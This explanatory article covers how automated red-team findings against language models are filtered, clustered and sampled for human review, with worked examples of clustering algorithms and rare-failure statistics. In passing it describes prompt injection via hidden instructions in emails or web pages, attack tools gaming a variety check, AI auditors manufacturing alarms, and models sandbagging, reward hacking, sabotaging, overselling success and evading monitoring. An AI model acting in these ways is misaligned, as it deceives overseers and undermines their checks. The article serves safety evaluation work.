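# Clustering automated red-team findings for human review

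## Why red-team findings are clustered, and the steps of the procedure

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an adversary exploits them or an ordinary user runs into them. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s for exercises that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour (Feffer, Sinha et al., *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024), and it reached AI through computer security. Red teaming a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and software agents, means writing inputs that lead the model to do something its developer does not want, such as explaining how to build a weapon or leaking a private file. In automated red teaming, a second AI system writes those inputs and can find more failures than people have time to read. A common response is to group similar failures, have people read a few from each group, and apply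 their verdict to the rest of that group.

### Where the findings come from

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic procedure. An attacking model generates test inputs, the tested model answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer is a failure. The judge in that paper was a small classifier trained to recognise offensive replies, but a judge can also be a few lines of code that look for a social security number, or another language model with written instructions. A finding is a test that the judge has marked as a failure, and it consists of the input, the output and the verdict. In the paper, half a million questions to one chatbot produced 18,444 findings.

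Newer attacking models adapt as they go. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model, also called GPT‑Red, that sends a prompt, observes the reply and tries again. It specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. It succeeded in 84% of one set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

Red-team findings are numerous partly because automated attacks take little human time. Microsoft's red team reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that fully manual work had become impractical, partly because it had a growing number of products to test. With an agent from the security firm Dreadnode, a single operator ran 674 attacks in about three hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. Single records can also be very long.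 When the evaluation organisation METR investigated a hacking incident involving AI agents, it faced about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, as Hall and Thompson report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026).

Many findings are near-copies of one another, because an attacking model that is rewarded for success tends to repeat whatever worked. Perez and colleagues trained one attacker that drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the same pattern in tools that attack agents. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it reuses the trick on task after task. One tool included a check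 meant to force variety, but it passed the check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

Other findings are false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for security testing, recounts a run with a large number of reported successes, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The judge had matched the phrase. How bad this gets depends on three quantities: the share *p* of attempts that truly succeed, the judge's sensitivity *s* (the chance that it flags a true success) and its false-positive rate *f* (the chance that it flags a harmless reply). By Bayes' rule, the share of findings that are real is

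*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*Agentic Security* puts simple pattern-matching judges at roughly *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 against modern models. If 5% of attempts truly succeed, about 14% of the findings are real.

Better judges exist, but they can miss many true failures. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a combination of three automated judges with human labels on 600 attempts. The combination wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless replies, but it missed 23.6% of the true failures (33% in biology). At the same 5% success rate, about 64% of the findings would be real, but the missed failures would never become findings, and the later steps could not recover them.

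The choice of judge also changes which outputs are collected for clustering. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges from published red-teaming papers on the same 1,040 responses. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, and the 112 on which they split included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks.

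False alarms can also follow patterns. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises the possibility that some new attacks are better at exploiting the judge but no better at breaking the tested model. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rosu and Wang found that AI auditors trained on simple rewards learned to manufacture alarming findings. A judge's recurring mistake can therefore produce a whole group of similar findings. This helps a reviewer, who can dismiss the group after reading a few, unless the group also contains a real failure.

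### From findings to verdicts

The procedure first filters out broken records and findings that look too weak to review. Perez and colleagues advise using an unreliable judge only to surface candidates, which other classifiers or people then check. A stricter filter saves reading time but loses real failures. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of language models that search software for vulnerabilities, re-examined 1,350 reports that had not passed the models' own second review. Of these, 88, or about one in fifteen, held up after independent review and proof checks.

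A program then removes exact duplicates, keeping one copy of each and a count of the others. This takes almost no compute, but it doesn't remove reworded copies, which are the larger problem.

The next step is to compare the remaining findings, usually by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Texts whose embeddings lie close together are treated as similar. Perez and colleagues embedded each question by averaging the vectors of its words. They did not embed the replies, so two similar questions ended up close together even if one drew a mild reply and the other a vile one.

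A language model can also write a short description of each record first, so that the descriptions are embedded. Rosu and Wang did this with 81,000 transcripts from their AI auditors. A small model summarised the strategy in each transcript in one paragraph. They then embedded and clustered the summaries, named each cluster and merged the clusters into 14 types. They were studying how the auditors behaved rather than how the tested models failed, but the steps are the same. Clustering summaries of strategy tends to group transcripts that share a strategy, and anything the summaries leave out cannot affect the grouping.

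A clustering algorithm, or a language model that reads the descriptions, then groups similar findings into clusters. Some algorithms need the number of clusters in advance, and others leave isolated findings outside every cluster. A simpler alternative is to sort findings by existing labels. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes the Dreadnode platform, which stores each finding with a severity, a score, the prompt and response, and the attack strategy that produced it, and reports results by attack type and harm category. Sorting by labels works for categories someone thought of beforehand, but clustering may also reveal a failure mode, a recurring way of failing that many findings share, for which nobody had a label.

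The reviewers take one or more representatives from each cluster to be judged on behalf of the other findings. A person reads each representative's input and output, decides whether the failure is real and rates its severity. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that language-model judges can overestimate severity, for instance by scoring a partial answer full of safety disclaimers as a complete success, and their platform lets people overrule the automated verdict. Practitioners seem to want human review. Of 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high expectations of automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, and one said that some content still needs manual review.

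If the representatives of a cluster all get the same verdict, the reviewers apply that verdict to the unread members, a step called label propagation. If the verdicts differ, the reviewers can read more members, split the cluster or leave it unresolved.

Clustering greatly reduces the time people spend reading findings. Suppose a run produces 10,000 findings and a person needs three minutes for each. Reading them all takes 500 hours, about three months of full-time work. If the findings fall into 100 clusters and a person reads three from each, the reading takes 15 hours, or two working days. Reading ten from each would take 50 hours. But with three per cluster, people read 300 findings and do not check the verdicts on the other 9,700.

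### What the review is for

Whether 9,700 unchecked verdicts matter depends on what the reviewers want to know. Feffer and colleagues found that the purpose of red-teaming exercises is often vague. They list questions for organisers, including whether an exercise should illustrate a handful of vulnerabilities, identify a broad range of them or assess the risk of a specific one. A slightly different division is more useful for reviewing findings.

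Someone who wants to understand how a model fails needs a clear example of each failure mode. The representatives therefore need to include every failure mode, but counts and a few wrong labels inside a cluster matter little.

Estimating how often a model fails requires a sample that reflects the whole. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of overselling success in around 2% of them and severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2%. An estimate like this can still be useful despite individual mistakes if the reviewers know roughly how frequent the mistakes are. The most typical member of each cluster makes a poor sample because selecting it hides the variation inside the cluster. The number of red-team findings in a cluster also depends on what the attacking model tended to try. Perez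 and colleagues therefore recommend examining small groups as well as large ones, because a failure that appears in only a few generated tests may be more common once people use the model.

Deciding whether any finding should block a release is the most demanding use of the procedure, because one unread finding could change the decision. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding a capability). Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but do not look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

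The AI developer Anthropic ran into a similar limit when it tested its pre-release audit on three sabotaging models. The automated auditor surfaced one of them on its own. A person found signs of the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour, which is nearly the opposite of reading a typical example from each cluster.

### What makes two findings alike

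Clustering requires choosing what "similar" means, which this section has not yet specified. Two findings can be alike in at least five ways, and findings that match in one way may differ in the others.

| Alike in | Two findings that match (invented) | How they can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Two questions about household chemicals | One reply is a vague warning, the other a working recipe |
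| Wording | Two emails with nearly the same hidden sentence | One asks for a newsletter, the other for the payroll file |
| Attack technique | An email and a web page that both claim the user's task is finished | The subject, the words and the damage |
| Cause | Two failures that the same repair would remove | Almost everything visible in the text |
| Consequence | Two attacks that both send a private file to a stranger | How the attack worked and what would stop it |

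Wording is the easiest of these for a computer to measure, but a difference in wording can mean very little, since capital letters and padding were enough to defeat the variety check. For that reason, the researchers in Zorz's account built PIPETTE, a system that sorts attacks by technique. Cause is harder to identify because the record often omits it. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* notes that models often describe one root cause in different words or place it in different parts of the code, while some reports combine several causes. A report that combines causes belongs in more than one cluster, but most procedures will assign it to only one.

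Human reviewers usually judge an output by its consequences, but they still have to choose a criterion. Wan and colleagues separate instruction compliance (the model did what the request asked) from harmful consequence (the output could do damage). Their annotator counted step-by-step help with weapons or hacking as a failure even if the steps would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. One request for fake news produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two of the judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. An embedding of the request would place that story near a convincing fabrication, even though only the fabrication would count as a failure under the annotator's criterion.

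Label propagation therefore depends on whether a person who read the whole cluster would reach the same verdict on every member as on the few examples reviewed. This condition can fail because the algorithm groups findings by features it can compute, often topic and wording, while the verdict concerns a cause to repair or a harm to prevent. The serious failure is missing a rare and severe finding in a large cluster whose representatives were all mild.

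## Clustering algorithms and rules for choosing representatives

A reviewer reads a dangerous finding only if the clustering algorithm gives it its own cluster or the rule for choosing representatives picks it from a larger one. Algorithms and rules vary widely in how they treat isolated findings, and the differences are easy to calculate in a small example.

Suppose each finding's embedding were a single number, its position on a line. Of the 100 findings from a run, 96 are at position 0, three are at 4 and one is at 10. The finding at 10 is dangerous and the other 99 are mild. The reviewers have time to read one representative from each of two clusters.

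### K-means

K-means needs the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. It looks for *k* centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each finding to its nearest centre. The usual algorithm starts from *k* trial centres and assigns each finding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its findings, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

With two clusters, one plausible grouping puts the three findings at 4 with the dangerous one. This cluster has its centre at 5.5 and a squared error of 3 × 1.5² + 4.5² = 27. The other plausible grouping leaves the dangerous finding alone and puts the three at 4 with the 96 at 0. That large cluster has its centre at about 0.12 and a squared error of about 46.5. The first grouping is therefore better by the k-means criterion, but it hides the dangerous finding among three mild ones.

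Because the dangerous finding is rare, k-means does not give it its own cluster. With two dangerous findings at 10, the squared error from joining them to the three would be 43.2, still less than 46.5. With three dangerous findings, it would be 54, and k-means would put them in their own cluster. A single dangerous finding would have to lie at about 12 or beyond to get its own cluster.

The result also depends on the starting centres. If k-means starts with centres at 0 and 10, it assigns the three findings at 4 to the centre at 0 and keeps them there, so the dangerous finding ends up alone. Practitioners usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest squared error, which in this example would discard the more useful grouping.

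Other clustering objectives lead to different choices of representatives. Mount (2025), in lecture notes on algorithms, describes two alongside k-means. K-median minimises the sum of unsquared distances from each point to its nearest centre, and k-center minimises the largest such distance.

| Objective | Dangerous finding joins the three at 4 | Dangerous finding alone | Preferred grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
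| K-median (sum of distances) | 6 | 12 | Joined |
| K-means (sum of squared distances) | 27 | 46.5 | Joined |
| K-center (largest distance) | 3 | 2 | Alone |

K-median minimizes the sum of the distances from findings to their cluster centers, and k-means minimizes the sum of the squared distances, so in both, a few findings moderately far from their centers can outweigh one that is very far. K-center minimizes only the largest distance, so the number of findings at each position doesn't affect the result.

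K-means also puts every finding in some cluster, however poorly it fits. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, call this partitioning, and reserve "clustering" for methods that look for natural groups and can leave points out. They also say that k-means implicitly assumes bell-curve-shaped clusters, and that partitioning gives poor results when the data contain no clear groups.

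Despite these limits, k-means takes little enough computation to use on very large collections. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) uses it to sort conversations between people and the Claude chatbot. Clio clusters short model-written descriptions instead of the full texts, as Rosu and Wang do in their study of AI auditors. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. To protect privacy, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or user accounts. This step makes sense for a study of common uses, but a red team that copied it would delete its rarest findings.

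### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering does not require choosing the number of clusters in advance. In its common, bottom-up form, every finding begins as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The merges form a tree, which reviewers can cut at a chosen distance or number of clusters. They can later split a branch that looks mixed.

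The result depends on how the algorithm measures the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest members, and complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest members. In the example, both rules first merge identical findings, which leaves groups at 0, 4 and 10. Because 4 is closer to 0 than to 10, both rules then merge the groups at 0 and 4 and leave the dangerous finding in its own cluster. Ward's method, another common choice, merges the pair that adds least to the squared error. It joins the dangerous finding to the three at 4, as k-means does.

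Single linkage can merge two clusters too early when a few stray points lie between them, a well-known weakness that McInnes and Healy call chaining. Red-team data may be prone to chaining because an attacking model that rewords its prompts a little at a time can produce a series of similar findings that connects two quite different attacks. Single linkage will then merge those attacks into one cluster. Complete linkage avoids chaining, but it can split a broad failure mode into several clusters.

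### HDBSCAN and noise points

HDBSCAN is a refinement of single linkage that looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones. McInnes and Healy describe the steps.

1. For each finding, compute the core distance, which is the distance to its *q*-th nearest neighbour. The user chooses *q*. Findings in crowded regions have small core distances.
2. Replace the ordinary distance *d*(*a*, *b*) between two findings with the mutual reachability distance, max{core(*a*), core(*b*), *d*(*a*, *b*)}. This pushes isolated findings away from everything else, so they are less likely to form a chain.
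3. Build a single-linkage tree from the new distances.
4. Go down the tree from the top and look at each split. If both branches contain at least the minimum cluster size, they count as two new clusters. If only one does, it continues the old cluster, and the findings in the smaller branch drop out.
5. Score each cluster by its stability and select the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total.

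Stability measures how long a cluster survives as the algorithm demands higher density. If density is λ = 1/distance, the stability of a cluster *C* is

Σ (λ at which the finding leaves *C* − λ at which *C* appears)

summed over the findings in *C*. Findings that end up outside every selected cluster are noise points.

In the example with a minimum cluster size of three and *q* = 2, HDBSCAN separates the dangerous finding first because it is 6 away from its nearest neighbours. A branch with one member is too small to be a cluster, so the finding becomes noise. The remaining 99 findings then split into two sensible groups, the 96 at 0 and the three at 4, both large enough to be clusters. With a minimum size of five, the default according to scikit-learn's *Demo of HDBSCAN clustering algorithm*, the three at 4 would also be too few to form a cluster.

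HDBSCAN labels a finding "noise" only because it has too few close neighbours, as one would expect of a rare failure. In this run, the only dangerous finding is also the only noise point, so reviewers will find it easily if they read the noise points but lose it if they discard them, as the name suggests they should.

The list of noise points is often long. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for hdbscan, a popular Python version of the algorithm, has an entry for users who find that most of their data has become noise. The entry recommends lowering the density setting, with the caveat that some data may simply be noisy.

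*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) groups software crashes that stem from the same bug. Some bugs cause only one crash in a test run, so it protects rare crashes by setting the minimum cluster size to two and *q* to one, and by counting each noise point as its own cluster. It also shortens its embeddings from 3,072 numbers to 64, because HDBSCAN and many other clustering algorithms work poorly on very long embeddings.

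### Grouping by a language model

A language model can also do the grouping, by writing a list of categories and sorting the findings into them. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to wrong answers on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. A model examines each wrong answer, identifies the first major error, and writes a short summary and a label. It then reads a first batch of labels, with a count for each, and proposes categories with names and descriptions. As it reads further batches, it adds, merges, edits or removes categories. After a final check for overlaps, the model assigns each label to exactly one category. The same steps can then be used to split each category into subcategories.

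This approach has an advantage over embedding distances because users can define similarity in the instructions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues asked for categories based on the skill the model lacked, so an error about anatomy belongs under "factual error" with errors about other subjects. A red team could ask for categories based on attack technique or consequence.

The instructions given to the model can also remove rare findings. ErrorMap's instructions set a maximum number of categories, forbid vague ones such as "Other", and tell the model that it may ignore ambiguous or low-quality items. The published list has 17 categories, produced from about 7,000 wrong answers. It leaves out rare and uninformative categories, and nearly 5% of the errors don't fit anywhere in it. That is a small loss for a map of common errors, but a reviewer looking for a rare failure would want to start with that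 5%.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a more conservative procedure to sort mistakes in the written reasoning of language models. A model reads the mistakes in batches and builds a list of categories. It must keep every existing category word for word and may add one only when a mistake fits nowhere else. A single unusual mistake can therefore create a category, and later batches cannot remove it. A separate pass merges near-identical categories and finalizes the list. The model then labels every mistake, retrying any it skipped until all have a label.

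Two steps in this procedure can still hide a rare finding. The merging pass can absorb its category into a larger one, and retrying until everything has a label can force a finding that fits no category into the nearest one, much as k-means does. The categories can also be very uneven. The final list had 56 subcategories, but one (long stretches of reasoning from an uncorrected false premise) held 927 of the 3,384 mistakes by one model. A reviewer would learn little about a group that large from three representatives.

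Wang and colleagues note that a second run can produce slightly different labels and counts. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues more generally that the categories in such lists depend on how fine a division their author chose and only approximate the underlying failure modes, which nobody observes directly. A readable name makes a category look more definite than a number would, but it is not evidence that the category's members share a cause.

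### Choosing representatives within a cluster

The simplest rule is to read each cluster's medoid, the member nearest the centre. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the member *u* of cluster *C* that minimises ‖*z*(*u*) − μ‖, where *z*(*u*) is the embedding of *u* and μ is the centre of *C*.

In the example, k-means has grouped the three findings at 4 with the dangerous one, around a centre of 5.5. The findings at 4 are 1.5 from the centre and the dangerous one is 4.5 away, so the reviewer reads one at 4 from this cluster and one at 0 from the other. Both are mild, and label propagation then marks the dangerous finding as mild too. Reading a second and third member in order of distance from the centre wouldn't help, because those are also at 4. The medoid illustrates a cluster well, but reading it is a poor way to check whether the cluster is uniform.

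A random pick from the cluster of four selects the dangerous finding a quarter of the time, but this chance shrinks quickly as clusters grow. Random picks also let reviewers estimate what share of a cluster is mild or severe, which medoids do not. However, most random picks from a large, repetitive cluster will be similar to each other.

Boundary members are those farthest from the cluster's centre. In the example, choosing them finds the dangerous finding immediately. This rule tests label propagation where its assumption is most likely to fail. If boundary members get the same verdict as central ones, the cluster is probably uniform. But in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, the boundary extends in many directions, and a few picks will cover only some of them. Boundary members may also be stray findings from a neighbouring cluster, and they illustrate the typical failure poorly.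 Huang and colleagues combine central and boundary failures for this reason.

### Farthest-first selection

Reviewers can also skip the clusters and choose representatives from the whole collection. Farthest-first selection starts with any finding and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far. Gonzalez (1985) introduced it in *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance* as a clustering method that assigns each unchosen item to the nearest chosen one.

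If the procedure starts at 0 in the example, its second pick is the dangerous finding at 10. The three findings at 4 are closer to 0 than to 10, so they join the large cluster, and reviewers don't see one of them until the third pick. The rule ignores how many findings lie at each point, so if it starts at 4, it still picks 10 second, and reviewers don't see any of the 96 findings at 0 until the third pick.

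Gonzalez proved that, with *k* clusters, farthest-first selection makes the largest distance between two members of the same cluster at most twice what the best possible grouping would give. To see why, let *h* be the largest distance from any finding to its nearest pick after *k* picks. The *k* picks and the finding at that distance make *k* + 1 items, all at least *h* apart. Any division into *k* clusters must put two of these items in the same cluster, so even the best grouping has two members of the same cluster at least *h* apart. In the farthest-first grouping, every finding is within *h* of its pick, so two findings that share a pick are at most 2*h* apart.

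The lecture notes *Clustering in metric spaces* (2013) give the same factor of two for k-center, an objective closer to what a reviewer wants. The largest distance from any finding to its nearest representative is at most twice what the best choice of representatives would achieve, but an individual finding can be much farther from its representative than it would be under that choice. Gonzalez also showed that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below two for his own objective unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently hard problems all have fast solutions.

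The last step of the proof relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Herter and colleagues point out that cosine distance, a common measure for embeddings, violates this rule. They scale every embedding to length one and use straight-line distance, which satisfies the inequality and ranks pairs in the same order as cosine distance.

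Farthest-first selection favors anything unusual, including garbage. If the example also contained a garbled record at 30, that record would be the second pick after 0, and a reviewer who stopped at two would never see the dangerous finding. A harmless reply that the judge flagged by mistake can use up a pick in the same way. The rule therefore works best after a filter has removed broken records.

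Experience with software testing suggests that the tradeoff can be worthwhile. *Fuzzers Need Taming*, a post on computer scientist John Regehr's blog, explains why a team sorting the output of fuzzers (programs that test software with random inputs) gave up on clustering. Clustering was slow and offered no way to rank the clusters. The team also suspected that the clustering software smoothed over outliers. The outliers were likely to be the interesting cases, because a few bugs cause most crashes and many bugs cause very few. The team switched to farthest-first order, which produces a ranked list that a reviewer can stop reading at any point.

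### Facility-location selection

Facility-location selection takes its name from the problem of siting warehouses close to customers. It chooses representatives so that findings, taken together, are as similar as possible to their nearest representative. *Submodlib* (2022), a paper on a software library for such problems, gives the score of a set *X* of representatives as

*f*(*X*) = Σ max *s*(*i*, *j*)

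where *s*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between findings *i* and *j*. The maximum runs over the representatives *j* in *X*, and the sum over all findings *i*. The paper notes the close relation to k-medoids, a version of k-means whose centres must be actual members of the data.

Computing the best set is too slow for large collections, so the usual method is greedy. It starts with no representatives and repeatedly adds the finding that raises the score most. In the example, let similarity be 10 minus distance. A representative at 0 scores 96 × 10 + 3 × 6 + 0 = 978, more than any other single choice. Adding a finding at 4 then raises the score by 16, while adding the dangerous finding raises it by only 10. The reviewers therefore read findings at 0 and 4, the same two mild positions that k-means with medoids gave.

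According to *Leveraging Sparsity for Efficient Submodular Data Summarization* (2017), the greedy method is also guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score for the same number of representatives, and improving on that fraction in general is NP-hard. The guarantee holds because adding a representative can only raise the score, and raises it by less as more are chosen.

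But the guarantee applies to the total score, not to individual findings. In the example, the best two representatives score 994 out of a possible 1,000. A single representative at 0 scores 978, or 98% of the best score for two, even though it leaves both smaller groups without a representative of their own. When most findings are near-copies, a set of representatives can score very high and still miss every rare failure.

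Facility location suits a reviewer who wants representatives that reflect most of the findings, and it is less likely than farthest-first selection to pick garbage. It needs more computation, since covering every pair among 10,000 findings takes about 50 million comparisons, while farthest-first selection of 100 representatives takes about a million. *Submodlib* mentions a common shortcut, storing only the similarities between near neighbours.

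### Adding severity to the choice

Neither guarantee covers severity, because both objectives depend only on distances or similarities. Suppose the embedding had placed the dangerous finding at 1 because it used nearly the same words as the 96 mild ones. Farthest-first selection starting from 0 would then pick 0 and 4. Those picks give the best possible two-way grouping by Gonzalez's measure, but a reviewer who read only them would miss the dangerous finding.

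Reviewers can change this by weighting each finding by its suspected severity. The facility-location score becomes Σ *w*(*i*) max *s*(*i*, *j*), and the 63% guarantee still holds as long as no weight is negative. If the dangerous finding is back at 10 and has weight *w*, choosing it second adds 10*w* to the score, while choosing a finding at 4 adds 12 + 4*w*. The dangerous finding is chosen if *w* is greater than 2, so tripling its weight is enough, but doubling it only produces a tie.

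*Submodlib* describes a general version of the method in which the findings to be represented can differ from those available for selection. A red team could use it to choose representatives for the high-severity findings alone. *apricot* (2019), a paper on another selection library, describes feature-based selection, which favours examples with extreme values of chosen features and does not aim for a representative sample. If severity were one of those features, feature-based selection would tend to pick findings with high severity scores.

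All these methods need a severity score before a person has read the finding, and that score usually comes from an automated judge. If the judge rates a dangerous finding as mild, severity weighting won't make it more likely to be selected. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that language-model judges can rate partial or evasive answers as severe, and if this happens often, those answers will fill the reading list. Choosing some findings by severity score and others by distance or at random makes the list less dependent on the judge.

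### How many clusters to allow

With a third cluster, k-means would have handled the example correctly, though reviewers would have had one more finding to read. But the reviewers did not know that there were three groups. Herter and colleagues rejected k-means for crashes partly because the right number of clusters could be anything from one to the number of crashes. Squared error can't be used by itself to choose *k*, since it keeps falling as *k* rises and reaches zero when every finding has its own cluster. McInnes and Healy consider the usual rules of thumb for choosing *k* subjective and often hard to apply.

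HDBSCAN replaces the choice of *k* with settings for cluster size and density, which have similar effects. The hdbscan documentation shows this on images of handwritten digits. Raising the minimum cluster size from 15 to 30 merges some clusters. Raising it to 60 leaves two clusters and labels most of the images as noise, largely because the density setting rises with it by default. Keeping the density setting at 15 restores most of the original clusters but not some of the smaller ones.

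A low minimum cluster size causes the opposite problem. Malzer and Baum (2019), in *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection*, clustered about 2,800 pick-up and drop-off points from a ride-sharing service. A minimum of four, chosen to keep small groups, broke the busy area around the train station into a very large number of tiny clusters. A higher minimum would have lost or merged the small groups elsewhere. They instead set a distance threshold below which clusters may not split further. For red-team findings, this would keep near-copies together and still preserve small groups far from them, but it would also keep together two failure modes that lie closer than the threshold.

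If an algorithm produces too many clusters and splits one failure mode into five, reviewers who read three findings from each cluster will read 15 instead of three. At three minutes per finding, that wastes 36 minutes. If it produces too few and merges two failure modes into one cluster, reviewers may never learn that the smaller one exists.

Herter and colleagues still prefer fewer clusters. GPTrace tries many distance thresholds, keeps the groupings that score well on two measures of quality, and picks the one with the fewest clusters to save people work. They argue that a bug missed this way will probably turn up again in a later round of testing and repair. This argument is reasonable for routine bug-fixing but much weaker for a decision about releasing a model, where a user may be the next to encounter a missed failure. Reviewers making that decision should accept more clusters and more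 reading.

Noise points add to the review time. If 5% of 10,000 findings are noise, reading them all takes 25 hours, compared with 15 hours for three representatives from each of 100 clusters. Reviewers who don't have time for this could read the noise points in farthest-first order and stop when the distance to the next pick falls below a set limit. Every unread noise point would then lie within that distance of one they had read.

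## The chance that a sample misses a rare, serious failure

Reviewers can miss a dangerous finding that lies inside a large cluster of mild ones, even if they read the noise points. They will read that finding only if it is among the cluster members they pick, and a short calculation gives the chance that they miss it.

### Random readings from one cluster

Suppose a cluster of *n* findings includes *m* dangerous ones, and a reviewer reads *r* members chosen at random. Write C(*n*, *r*) for the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. Of the C(*n*, *r*) possible selections, C(*n* − *m*, *r*) contain only mild findings. All selections are equally likely, so the chance of missing every dangerous finding is

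C(*n* − *m*, *r*) / C(*n*, *r*)

If a cluster of 500 findings contains five dangerous ones, a reviewer who reads three at random will miss all five with probability (495/500) × (494/499) × (493/498), or 97%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes 225 readings, which is almost half the cluster and more than 11 hours of work at three minutes each. If only one finding were dangerous, it would take 475 readings. The cluster with five dangerous findings has a purity of 99% if the other 495 share one cause, so a high purity score does not show that three readings are enough.

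In larger clusters, the number of members a reviewer needs to read depends mostly on the share that are dangerous. A cluster of 5,000 with 50 dangerous members has the same 1% share, and reading about 290 members lowers the chance of missing all 50 to 5%.

Reading the same number of findings from every cluster can be worse than ignoring the clusters and sampling at random. A random sample of 300 from a run of 10,000 findings covers 3% of them and has an 86% chance of missing all five dangerous ones. Reading three findings from the cluster of 500 covers only 0.6% of that cluster, so the chance of missing all five there is 97%. Clustering helps when the five dangerous findings have a cluster to themselves, because any finding read from it will be one of the five.

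Always reading the medoid can be even worse. If the dangerous findings differ from the mild ones in any way the embedding captures, they tend to lie away from the cluster's centre, and the medoid is almost certain to be mild. If severity is unrelated to position, the medoid is about as good as one random pick. It is better than a random pick only when the dangerous findings lie near the centre.

Each repeat of a test also gives random sampling another chance to pick a dangerous finding. If a red team runs a similar test 20 times and reads three random members of this cluster each time, it has about a 45% chance of reading at least one dangerous finding. The team may see much the same mild finding all 20 times if it reads the medoid instead.

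### What a clean sample rules out

If a share *p* of the findings is dangerous, the probability that *n* randomly chosen findings are all mild is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, provided *n* is above 30. If reviewers read 300 random red-team findings and none is dangerous, they can be 95% confident that the dangerous share is at most about 1%, which still allows up to 100 dangerous findings in a run of 10,000.

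With three readings the rule of three no longer works, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 63% on the share of dangerous members. So even if three representatives are chosen at random and all are mild, most of the cluster could still be dangerous.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up such limits makes the result needlessly pessimistic. Suppose a run has 100 clusters of equal size and reviewers read three random members of each, all mild. Adding up the separate limits would allow 63% of the whole run to be dangerous, while treating the 300 readings as one sample gives 1%. Reviewers can defend the 1% for the run as a whole, but when they propagate labels they are judging each cluster separately, and the limit for a single cluster is still 63%.

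### How much remains unseen

A different calculation estimates how many of the findings belong to failure modes that nobody has read yet. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, studied random samples of animals and credited Alan Turing with the main formula. If *n*₁ species appear exactly once in a sample of *N* animals, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about

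*n*₁ / *N*

If you remove one animal from the sample, its species is missing from the rest only if that species was seen exactly once. This is true for a share *n*₁/*N* of the animals. The next animal is in nearly the same position, so the chance that its species is new is about *n*₁/*N*.

In red teaming, failure modes take the place of species. If reviewers read 300 findings at random and see 12 modes exactly once each, about 4% of all the findings belong to modes that nobody has seen. In a run of 10,000 findings, that is about 400, which could be a dozen unseen modes with about 33 findings each or 400 modes with one each. The estimate does not take into account how severe the modes are, and it rises when reviewers divide the modes more finely, because more of them then appear only once.

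The estimate is also rough at this sample size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any distribution of modes, 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*N*), where γ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds the bound. With 300 readings and γ = 5%, the bound is about 30 percentage points, so the guaranteed range runs from zero to 34%. Reducing the bound to five points would take more than 10,000 readings. The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely tracked the true unseen share in simulations on two artificial distributions.

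Reviewers may need more than one example of a failure mode to judge it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from cases with no examples to cases with fewer than a chosen number, so reviewers could also estimate what share of findings belongs to modes for which they have read fewer than, say, three examples.

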